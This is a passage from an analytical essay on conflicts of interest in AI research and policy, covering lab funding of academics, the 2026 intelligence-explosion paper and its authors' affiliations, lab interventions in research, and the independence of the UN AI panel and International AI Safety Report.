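Companies also fund a good deal of academic research on AI. In 2020 Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. They traced the funding of computer scientists at four leading universities and found that financial ties to the big companies were common. Such ties are not evidence of a tobacco-style campaign, because a company that makes AI has many ordinary reasons to pay people who study it, including the hope of hiring their students.

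In December 2025, a citation study by Gnewuch and colleagues found that AI papers funded by large technology companies influenced later work more than other papers did, and that they tended to cite one another, a pattern the researchers called insularity. This could mean that industry-funded authors ignore outside criticism, or that they cite the few other people working on the same very large models, which few universities can afford to train.

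The control of data that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe lets companies influence research without paying for it. A researcher who wants to know how often a model deceives its users would need a sample of real conversations, which the company holds. If the company shares them only with researchers it trusts, it creates a selection effect in who can study the question.

In 2024, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts about how companies influence regulation. The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems policymakers discuss, followed by direct advocacy such as lobbying. They also described controlling information, funding academics, influencing the media, and benefiting from officials' admiration for successful technology companies. The interviews are a useful guide to where to look because they show what experienced people worry about,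 but they cannot show how often any of these methods works.

The data problem is most severe for evaluators, because much of what they want to examine exists only inside the company. METR has acknowledged that no law requires a lab to let it test a model before release. An evaluator could lose access after a harsh report and never learn whether the report was the reason. Outsiders would see only that the next evaluation never appeared.

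## Do lab-affiliated authors reach different conclusions about AI risk?

Nobody has compared lab-affiliated and independent authors on AI risk as thoroughly as medical researchers have compared sponsored and independent drug trials. One obstacle is that a drug company plainly wants its drug to look good, whereas a lab could gain or lose from a warning about AI. There is better evidence on the narrower question of how labs have reacted when researchers criticised their products or conduct.

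### What would a lab want its authors to conclude?

In 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Gold reports in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*. Regulatory capture means that a company turns the rules meant to restrain its industry to its own advantage. On this theory, Anthropic frightens legislators into passing rules that it can afford to follow but smaller rivals cannot.

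Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had supported a California transparency law that exempted developers with annual revenue below $500 million, and that many start-ups were its customers. This is a good answer to the charge about small rivals but a weaker one about large rivals, because Anthropic already published much of what the law required and so had less to change.

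The labs do not all want the same rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for more AI regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and several of OpenAI's largest investors have together given more than $100 million to a group that opposes state-level rules and favours a national framework. OpenAI itself makes no such donations, according to Gold. A study that lumped together all authors with lab ties could therefore miss opposing biases that cancelled each other out.

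Warnings might also help sell the technology. Richard Seymour argues in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) that insiders who talk about extinction are really claiming that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. He adds, correctly, that the talk hasn't hurt business, but business might have grown as fast without it.

A warning can also seriously harm a lab, since legislators who believe it may delay a product or limit what the company can build. A lab that worries mainly about this would prefer its authors to call the risks speculative. A lab trying to sell a chatbot to hospitals would prefer them not to dwell on the chatbot's mistakes.

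| If a lab mainly wants to | Its authors would tend to | This would be hard to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Advertise its models' power | Stress what future models could do | Detailed accounts of its own failures |
| Burden its rivals | Ask for rules that it already meets | Rules that would cost it more than others |
| Avoid regulation | Call the risks speculative and ask for more evidence | Support for binding limits on development |
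| Reassure customers | Play down faults in products already on sale | Criticism of its current models |

A lab could tolerate or even welcome alarming reports about future AI, since they can make its technology seem powerful, while discouraging reports about the harm its products do now. Anyone testing for influence should therefore count conclusions about the two subjects separately.

### What surveys of experts can tell us

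A few surveys compare experts in industry with those elsewhere. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of about 1,000 American AI experts, roughly 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with about 40% of those at private companies. The gap is large, but the question was about trust in companies, and people tend to think better of the industry they work in.

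The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel on the future of AI. In 2025 it reported no systematic differences between the forecasts of AI progress made by computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in industry. If industry experts exaggerated what AI will soon be able to do, their forecasts should have stood out.

Neither comparison isolates lab staff. "Industry" includes people who use AI at banks and start-ups, whose interests may be quite different from those of an OpenAI employee with shares. A survey large enough to study lab staff separately is feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% agreement, researchers would need about 385 people in each group, and the large labs employ many more than that.

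Even a clear difference would have at least three possible explanations. Pay and colleagues might influence what lab staff conclude. Staff might have joined the lab because of what they already believed. Or they might know more, because they use models that nobody outside the company has seen.

Researchers could partly separate these explanations by questioning the same people before and after they change jobs, and by recording their forecasts and checking them later. If lab staff expected faster progress than others did and turned out to be right, private information would be a better explanation than a wish to impress investors.

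### The intelligence explosion paper

The most prominent recent warning with lab-affiliated authors is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published on 28 September 2026. Chan, Winter and colleagues consider whether AI systems that do AI research could build better successors, which would speed up the research further, until years of progress took months or less. The 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known academics in the field.

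#### Who signed it, and as what

The author list gives a company affiliation for four people: Pachocki, Clark, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and the economist Anton Korinek, who is listed under both the University of Virginia and Anthropic. Others may have had company ties too. Dawn Song is listed only under the University of California, Berkeley, but *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that she is also Meta's vice president of AI research.

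The author list gives Ben Bariach's affiliation as Oxford, although he signed an employees' letter in July as Microsoft staff. It lists Thore Graepel under University College London, but in June *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) also listed him under Google DeepMind. Both men may have changed jobs in between. Between four and seven of the 22 authors had a company tie, depending on how one counts, so a reader who relied on the author list might miss almost half of those ties.

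Stan reports that the authors wrote in a personal capacity, and Infocom, a Greek technology news site, says this specifically of Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz. This means that their companies have not endorsed the text, but it doesn't remove a salary or a shareholding. Clark, for example, would still have a financial interest in Anthropic's value even after giving away the 80% of his wealth he has pledged. News coverage also tends to link the authors to their employers. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, introduces them as researchers and policy leaders "including at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft".

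#### How the argument works

If AI systems did all the research, each improvement in software would in effect add researchers, because the same computers could run more or better AI systems. But improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Chan and colleagues compare the two effects with a ratio, r. Progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1, continues at the same pace if r is 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

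The estimates of r come from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which covers three areas of AI research and gives central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. Using the average of these, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, and a year's progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

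The estimates are very uncertain, with 90% intervals (ranges judged 90% likely to contain the true values) of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, which would mean no explosion. Small differences compound with each doubling. On the average figures, the ninth doubling would take about two weeks, but if each doubling took 7% longer than the one before, the ninth would take nearly eight months.

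Chan and colleagues also say that the data may push r too high, because computing power was growing quickly in the years covered and may have caused some of the progress credited to software. Other omissions could push r too low. If experiments need ever more computing power as models grow, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not cause an explosion. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress.

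An author who only wanted to advertise would have had little reason to make such substantial concessions. They are easier to find in the body and supplementary notes than in the press coverage. Olson first writes that the authors say self-improving models "will create" an intelligence explosion, and mentions only later that they consider it far from certain.

#### Figures from the companies

The claim that automation is already well advanced relies heavily on figures the labs published about themselves. Anthropic reported that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Anthropic has acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings behind the second figure.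 Clark co-wrote the Anthropic report that supplied the first, so he is citing his own earlier work.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check either number, and both are awkward measures of progress. A company that lets AI write 80% of its code could gain much less than that figure suggests if the other 20% is the hard part or if staff spend their time correcting the AI's code. Chan and colleagues note that a model that does well on tests may not raise productivity at work, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. They describe the labs' voluntary reporting as incomplete and uneven, and want governments to consider making it compulsory and standardised.

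The main argument would still hold without the companies' figures, which mainly affect how urgent the matter seems. The estimates of r come from outside the labs, as does the suggestion that AI could be completing months-long research projects by mid-2028, which extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizons.

However, the outside evidence comes from a small group of people. Whitfill co-wrote the study that estimates r, another on whether computing power will be a bottleneck, and a third that the September paper cites for the claim that productivity gains are approaching the threshold for an explosion. Korinek and Tom Davidson, who both co-wrote the September paper, also co-wrote the study it cites on tasks that resist automation. Ho is among the people thanked for feedback. These do not amount to four independent confirmations. But the September paper does report the study on computing power,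 which counts partly against an explosion.

#### What the authors ask for

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring independent auditors to work inside some AI companies. Anthropic had already committed to this on 12 September, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to match it. A Romanian report on the paper, HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, also notes that both companies had accepted independent evaluators. The recommendation would therefore have required little more of Pachocki's and Clark's employers, while binding competitors that had promised less.

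That fits Sacks's theory, but authors who think auditors are a good idea would probably recommend them even if two companies had already agreed to them. A legal requirement would also be harder for the companies to abandon than a promise.

Other proposals would burden the labs more, including limits on how much AI capabilities can increase in a given period, options to pause particular research in data centres, and reports on how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. The authors think the strictest reporting and auditing rules should probably apply to the companies with the most capable systems, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They also warn that a government could misuse badly designed rules to slow down everyone except a favoured company. This makes it harder to read the paper as an attempt to burden small rivals.

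Still, most of these are things policymakers "should consider", and a lab risks little by supporting a limit that no government is likely to impose. A summary by GovAI, also titled *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, is blunter and calls for "a speed limit on capabilities growth". GovAI is a think tank that employs two of the paper's authors and depends on some of the same philanthropists as other AI safety groups. Summaries are usually blunter than the papers they describe, so the difference is only weak evidence that the lab-affiliated authors wanted softer wording.

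*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024 with no author from OpenAI or Anthropic, allows a rough comparison because Hinton, Bengio, Song and four others helped to write both it and the 2026 paper. The 2024 paper already warned that humanity could lose control of AI systems, so that concern did not originate with the 2026 paper's lab-affiliated authors. Some of its demands were firmer, including that governments must be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable models and to halt it if necessary.

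The gentler wording in 2026 may have been needed to get people from the labs to sign. But it could also reflect the paper's more speculative subject or its other new authors, including one from a think tank that generally favours innovation over regulation. Only the drafts could show who asked for which wording. Because everyone signed the same text, readers cannot tell from it whether the lab-affiliated authors privately think differently from the rest.

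#### What critics say

Much of the criticism concerns the wider warnings of September 2026. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the AI industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate, and quotes the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed". On this view, journalists treat the people who build AI, whether enthusiastic or frightened, as the natural authorities on it, and treat everyone else as sceptics.

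This fair point about who gets heard also applies to author lists. Yann LeCun, who is often named with Hinton and Bengio as a founder of modern AI, took no part in the paper. He doubts that current language models will reach human-level intelligence. If the organisers approached only people who already took an intelligence explosion seriously, the agreement among those people is weak evidence that an explosion is likely. But the objection does not identify a mistake in the argument.

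Ramez Naam, a technology writer, challenged the evidence more directly in a September guest post, arguing that an intelligence explosion is not imminent. He read the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. Smith, who had published Naam's post, doubts that discussions of AI safety should centre on such an event (*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). If Smith is right, the paper could be accurate and still distract from more important questions, much as accurate research on asbestos distracted from cigarettes.

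Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, replies to people who would rather dismiss the AI people's whole outlook as charlatanry. He points out that many well-informed people take it seriously, including some with impressive forecasting records. A good record is a better reason to listen than a job title because it does not depend on the forecaster's employer.

### The employees' letter

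In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier", a phrase that usually means deliberately slowing AI progress. By 28 July it had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy of the list made by akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*.

The letter fits poorly with the theory that warnings are advertising. Almost a quarter of the signatories (267) were anonymous, and an anonymous account executive or engineer gains no publicity by signing. Presumably some of them thought signing openly could harm their careers.

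But Amodei, Pachocki and other senior executives signed under their own names, so employees at Anthropic and OpenAI had little reason to think their bosses would disapprove. A slowdown that applied to everyone might also suit companies that are already ahead. This evidence therefore fits the theory that labs want to burden rivals better than the theory that they want to advertise. Anthropic's share of the signatures could be large because the company influences its staff, or because it has always attracted people who worry about AI.

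One signatory, Jacob Coxon, has since given stronger evidence of sincerity. He resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September and accused his current and previous employers of "gambling with our lives", Prospect reports. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, he left before his shares had vested, so he didn't yet fully own them. That makes it hard to describe his warning as a sales pitch, although he could still be mistaken.

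### A call for more evidence

Papers by researchers with company ties can also be reassuring about AI risk. In 2024, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that would be hard to reverse. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that five of the 17 had industry affiliations the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies including Databricks, Together.ai and World Labs.

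In October 2024, a notice was added to the article stating that several authors had unlisted affiliations and that the piece reflected only their personal views. The notice did not name the affiliations, so readers still had to look them up. Casper and colleagues consider this a failure of ethical disclosure in a political article, and that seems right, since naming the companies would have taken one sentence.

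They go too far when they call the ties "conveniently hidden". Several of these researchers were well known as company founders, and a job at Meta would have been hard to conceal. Only the Meta executive clearly worked for a lab, meaning a company that develops the most capable models.

The lack of disclosure does not explain the article's conclusion either, although a call for stronger evidence could delay regulation, which would benefit an AI company. Casper and colleagues identified no such ties for the other 12 authors, who signed the same text. One of them, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, had made a similar case in a book.

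Casper and colleagues also present three unlabelled quotations and invite readers to guess which come from the debate on AI and which from earlier debates on tobacco and fossil fuels. The quotations sound alike, but this does not establish a similar motive, because people ask for more evidence both when they want to stall and when the evidence is thin.

Their stronger argument is that thin evidence may be a reason to delay rules that limit what developers can do with AI, but is a reason to quickly adopt rules about how they do it, such as duties to register large models, report incidents or let outsiders assess risks. These rules, they argue, would produce the missing evidence. Chan and colleagues make a similar case for compulsory reporting. A lab that sincerely wanted policy to follow the evidence should have little objection to either proposal.

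Song has co-written papers on both sides. She was one of 17 authors on the 2024 paper, though not one of the five with undisclosed ties, and Casper and colleagues thank her for discussing their critique. Two years later, when she was at Meta, she signed the paper calling for urgent preparation for an intelligence explosion. If Meta had an interest in playing down the risk, that does not seem to have kept her from signing.

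### When labs have objected to research

Cases in which managers intervened provide more direct evidence, although the public usually learns of them from people who were unhappy with the outcome.

In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for research on "sensitive topics" that required authors to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams. A senior manager told researchers who had written a paper on recommendation systems, the software that suggests videos and articles, to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges.

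Reuters compared a draft with the published paper. The draft expressed concern that such systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation, whereas the published version said they could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The published version also no longer credited the Google researchers, for reasons Reuters could not establish. This is unusually good evidence because it includes both an instruction and a change to the text in the same direction.

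The report came three weeks after Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left in a dispute over her paper on the dangers of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored work on reducing the harms it described. He also said Google supported research on AI ethics and was trying to improve its review process. Peer reviewers normally ask authors to mention relevant work too, but they do not normally work for the company that sells the technology.

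In October 2023, Helen Toner, an OpenAI board member who worked at a Georgetown University think tank, co-wrote a paper on how governments and companies can signal their intentions. She and her co-authors argued that the release of ChatGPT had pushed competitors to hurry, and contrasted this with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot. The *New York Times* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reprimanded Toner after the paper was published. He thought it was dangerous for the company while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it, and told colleagues that any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis.

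Altman had some reason to worry, since readers would give extra credence to a director who criticised her own organisation, which also made the criticism valuable. Toner's conclusions did not change, because the paper was already out and she had another employer. An author who depended on OpenAI for a salary might have learned to be more careful.

The third case concerns jobs. In December 2025 *Wired* reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects. It also reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left in recent months. One was Tom Cunningham, who now works at METR. In a parting message, he told colleagues that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate.

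Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in a memo that the company should talk about hard subjects but was also responsible for building solutions, because it was putting AI into the world. An OpenAI spokesman said the team did rigorous work on both the benefits of AI and the disruption it might cause, and that the company had widened its economic research. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without seeing the studies OpenAI did not publish. Cunningham's account is more credible because he gave up his job, though people who resign also have reason to justify their decision.

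In all three cases the company objected to criticism of its own products or conduct. None involved a forecast that future AI might escape human control, or a manager who asked an author to make a danger sound worse. One would expect this if labs mainly want to reassure customers and regulators about what they already do. But three cases are very few, and they may be a biased selection, because researchers may be more likely to complain to a journalist about having to tone down a finding than about being encouraged to write a dramatic warning.

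### Two accounts of one test

Labs also have to choose which of several accurate figures to emphasise. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI systems can work out how to succeed in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the test, released it in March 2026. People can solve all of the environments, but the best score by a leading model at release was 0.5%.

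On 3 September the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. They differ because of the harness, the software that passes information to the model and manages what it can remember. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness the foundation uses for every company's model, and 99.9% with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test, meaning that its score leaves almost no room for improvement. The ARC Prize Foundation uses the 62.7% figure to compare models and said it was not claiming that Astra had reached human-level general intelligence. OpenAI's account is defensible, since customers who use its tools may care most about what the model can do with them. But a reader who saw only the 99.9% figure might credit the model alone with a result that depended partly on the software around it. The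 foundation also has an interest, because a test that models have mastered attracts less attention than one they still fail.

It was hard to know whether OpenAI would have preferred METR's estimates of an earlier model's time horizon to be high or low. Here OpenAI announced the more impressive figure, even though it could alarm a regulator, so it seems to have cared more about advertising than about reassurance. The lower score was still far above the 0.5% of six months earlier, and a policymaker who ignored OpenAI's claim because of its source would have missed most of the news.

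## How independent are the international expert panels on AI?

Policymakers who would rather not rely on the labs' own authors can turn to a report from the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI or to the International AI Safety Report, which governments requested at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Both groups of experts call themselves independent, but some members of the UN panel work for AI companies, and governments helped choose people for both projects.

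### Who sits on the UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 to report each year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Governments excluded military uses from the panel's scope before it had any members.

According to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The Secretary-General recommended 40, and the General Assembly appointed them to three-year terms in February 2026. Members serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments or employers.

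The reviewers had about 65 candidates for every place, so they could have chosen a panel with almost any outlook. McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that the UN treats the global spread of AI as inevitable and necessary. If he is right, officials may have preferred candidates who shared this view. This is a guess, and testing it would require comparing the people they chose with those they rejected.

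At least six of the 40 members of the United Nations panel work for companies that develop or sell AI, according to the biographies on the UN's *Panel Members* page. Joëlle Barral leads AI research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse runs a Microsoft lab in Kenya. Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce, Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, and Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing. At least four others run or co-founded smaller firms, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud. The page lists nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

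Company researchers know things that outsiders do not, which is a good reason to consult them but a weaker reason to make them authors. In *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested that a separate industry council advise the experts and that each working group include at most three people with industry ties. The UN, however, included company employees as full members of the panel.

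The influence of six members depends on how the panel makes decisions. If a finding needed 90% support, five objectors could block it, but under simple majority voting the other 34 could approve it without any of the six. The panel describes its first report as a "broad consensus" but does not define the term. The six would also have to want the same thing, which is doubtful given how different their employers are.

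Some members have ties to governments too. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy for the Japanese government, one of the panel's donors. Neznamov chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. When the General Assembly made the appointments, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert Russia had nominated, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports.

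### The Umeå critique

The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, in time for a UN conference on AI governance that month. A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised the report in a Tech Policy Press article, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They argue that readers have to take the panel's independence on trust, but they do not claim that anyone has captured it. The report and the UN's other documents support some of their points better than others.

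On the last page of its report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for the "financial and in-kind contributions" that made its work possible. It doesn't give the amounts or say whether any conditions were attached, so readers cannot tell whether a given donor paid for nearly everything or provided only minor in-kind help.

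There is no obvious sign that donations bought places on the panel. Germany has two members, the most any country may have, but so do the United States and China, which are not listed as donors. Japan and Spain have one each.

The United Nations' *FAQ* states that members must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. Tucker and colleagues say that the panel has published no declarations, so readers cannot see what members disclose to the UN. The FAQ does not explain who reviews the disclosures or whether a member with a conflict has to stay out of a discussion.

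Even the obvious ties are not easy to find in the report. Its list of members gives each person's country but not their employer, so Barral is listed under "France" and readers have to look elsewhere to learn that she works for Google DeepMind. According to a short section on independence, members have promised not to take instructions from governments or anyone else. That rules out the crudest kind of influence, but experts can favour a sponsor without being told to, as the auditors described earlier did with their client.

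Tucker and colleagues also say that the report smooths over disagreement, although the panel's mandate includes documenting it. They quote the report as saying that "no member endorses every point". The disclaimer's wording is that no member "is expected to endorse every single point", so some members may have done so. The misquotation makes the panel sound more divided than the original wording does.

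Still, their main point seems fair. The executive summary describes uncertain evidence and possible catastrophes but never mentions any disagreement among the members, though forty experts from such different fields and countries presumably had some.

In September, panel members spoke in New York about recent warnings that AI could kill everyone. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* quotes Barral, who works at an AI lab, as saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful". This may hint at an employer's influence, since a lab that wanted to reassure regulators would welcome such a remark. But Maria Ressa, a journalist who co-chairs the panel, also criticised the way people talk about AI risk, and her biography lists no job at an AI company. The other co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that experts still disagree about what they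 can plausibly extrapolate from the evidence, but the article doesn't say who disagrees or why.

### Whose evidence the panel used

The Umeå researchers' most interesting objection is that the report relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them, even though it warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. The executive summary gives a similar warning, describing the institutions needed for independent assessment as "embryonic".

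One of the panel's examples is the finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The figure appears to come from METR, which takes no money from AI labs but relies on them for free tokens and access to unreleased models. The panel attributes the figure to "one study" and does not mention METR or its relationship with the labs.

The summary's account of AlphaFold is a better example. It says that this AI system has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins and that over three million researchers use them. It does not mention that AlphaFold is a Google DeepMind product, and the number of users probably comes from the company. Barral's place on the panel may not have influenced the choice of AlphaFold, because almost anyone would choose it as an example.

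Similarly, the report cites a post from Sberbank's technology arm about an update to its GigaChat model. Neznamov works for Sberbank, but the citation looks more like part of a list of models from around the world than a favour to his employer. The neighbouring references describe models from Japan, South Korea and India, as well as one from Yandex, another Russian company.

Sometimes only a developer has the evidence. The panel also cites Anthropic's account of a cyber-espionage campaign that used AI, and nobody else could have seen everything Anthropic saw. Leaving out this account would make the report less informative, but the panel could have marked which claims rely only on what a company reported. Tucker and colleagues ask for something similar.

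### What the panel chose to emphasise

Tucker and colleagues also think the report puts too much weight on the most advanced AI and catastrophic risks, and too little on the harm and inequality that existing systems cause. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members. According to the panel's website, the report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, which gives their criticism some support.

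In the table of contents, three of the eight main findings are about the concentration of AI development and unequal access to it, and they cover pages 16 to 21. The finding on AI agents, which act with little supervision, takes up about a page. In the executive summary, sexual abuse images and harm to mental health come before the paragraph on catastrophe.

Other critics complain of different biases. McNeil thinks the report puts too much emphasis on spreading AI, which would make poorer countries more dependent on the same few companies. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel's definition of AI, "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act", leaves out the people who develop it. He is right about the definition, but he also quotes a passage in which the panel attributes harm mainly to decisions about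 design and deployment, so it did not ignore developers altogether.

These criticisms can be true together, but they do not suggest that the panel served a single interest. A company might like the panel's enthusiasm for adoption but dislike its passages on concentrated power.

The critics have ties of their own, which the Umeå group disclosed. Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she has some stake in its success. The group's research centre receives grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation. The group's article does not state the amounts either, though an opinion article has less need to than a UN report.

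### The Byline Times allegation

On 25 September the British news outlet Byline Times published a more serious allegation, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic (Ahmed, 2026). The article was headlined *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*.

The UN asks panel members to disclose their interests because some are likely to have conflicts. The panel's independence depends on how the UN handles those conflicts.

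A tie to a lab's funder is also looser than a tie to the lab. A panel could be connected to the funder through its own donors or through an organisation that employs one of its members. The strength of the tie would depend partly on whether the funder still owns shares in the lab. Jaan Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic, could gain from its growth, but someone who donated to OpenAI when it was a small non-profit might gain nothing.

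The July report contains conclusions that such funders would have little reason to want. It warns that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries could undermine democratic accountability, and says there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. The second warning could conceivably help funders by making the technology seem powerful, but the first is hard to explain that way. These conclusions do not show what the panel may have left out.

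### The International AI Safety Report

Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one person to the advisory panel for the 2026 International AI Safety Report, published in February (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). More than 100 experts contributed, and according to the report, they had full discretion over its content.

The government nominees advise the chair but do not approve the text, so a nominee who dislikes a finding can argue against it but cannot remove it. In the report's *Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that the advisory panel "provided technical feedback only" and did not endorse any policy.

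Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology publishes the report in its own series. It could in theory refuse to publish an edition it disliked, though 28 other governments would notice if it did.

Companies could also comment, since the report thanks reviewers from industry. The reviewers' names alone do not show what they asked for or got, so an outsider would need their comments and the writers' replies to judge their influence. The 2025 update does at least print many contributors' affiliations next to their names, unlike the UN report.

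This arrangement leaves a lot to the chair, Bengio, who has ultimate responsibility for the report. He also co-chairs the UN panel and signed the September paper on an intelligence explosion. He is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI safety and would probably find it easier to raise money if governments were worried about AI. That gives him a professional interest in warning about AI, though he may have taken the job because he was already concerned about the danger.

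Three more members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf, are listed as contributors to the Safety Report. The report also lists an "A. Gill", evidently Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. Most members of each group are not in the other, but the person with the most influence over both reports is in both. If the two reports' errors had a correlation of 0.5, their agreement would provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent reports.

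However, the Safety Report's contributors do not all think alike. They include Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2024 call for strong evidence before regulation, and Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the critique of it.

### How the climate panel differs

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual model for bodies like the UN's AI panel, and it has stricter rules on conflicts of interest. Tucker and colleagues report that IPCC experts disclose their interests confidentially and that a standing committee reviews the disclosures. This known committee is the main difference between the two panels, since neither makes its experts' forms public. The World Health Organization reveals more, disclosing experts' interests before meetings and reports, as does the European Medicines Agency, which puts individual declarations in a searchable database.

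The IPCC's member governments set its rules together. By contrast, *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, describes how governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel. They instead adopted a vague resolution that did not specify how the panel should set its rules of procedure, according to Tony Oweke, who wrote the piece and previously represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

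Governments have much more control over the IPCC's wording than over that of either AI report. They approve its Summary for Policymakers line by line, and this is the part officials are most likely to read. Tucker and colleagues consider this approval process the most serious threat to the IPCC's independence, ahead of funding. They also say it is unclear whether the AI panel faces anything similar, but the UN's published rules largely resolve this. The panel claims full discretion over its report, and the UN says the findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

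The UN still provides the panel's staff, and the UN technology office that coordinates them has its own policies to promote. As a partial safeguard, three people from the United Nations University who helped draft and edit the report answer to the panel on matters of substance. But they must share what they write with the rest of the secretariat, so officials can see drafts, though they have no right to change them.

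A government that has approved a summary line by line will find it awkward to dismiss later. But line-by-line approval also lets governments weaken sentences they dislike. For example, the AI panel's report states that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, and that companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. If governments had to approve that passage, American and Chinese officials could try to soften it, perhaps on behalf of the companies.

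## Which safeguards make reports more accurate?

Changing who chooses and pays the assessor has the strongest evidence of the common safeguards. Disclosure is much more widely used, but it helps only if readers adjust by the right amount, and it can also change how the author behaves.

### Disclosure

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore argue in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosing a conflict can make advice worse. Cain's dissertation describes the experiment, in which 147 students acted as either advisers or estimators. The advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested what each was worth. The estimators saw a jar from about three feet away for about ten seconds, read an adviser's suggestion and then guessed the jar's value. They earned more the closer their guess was to the true value.

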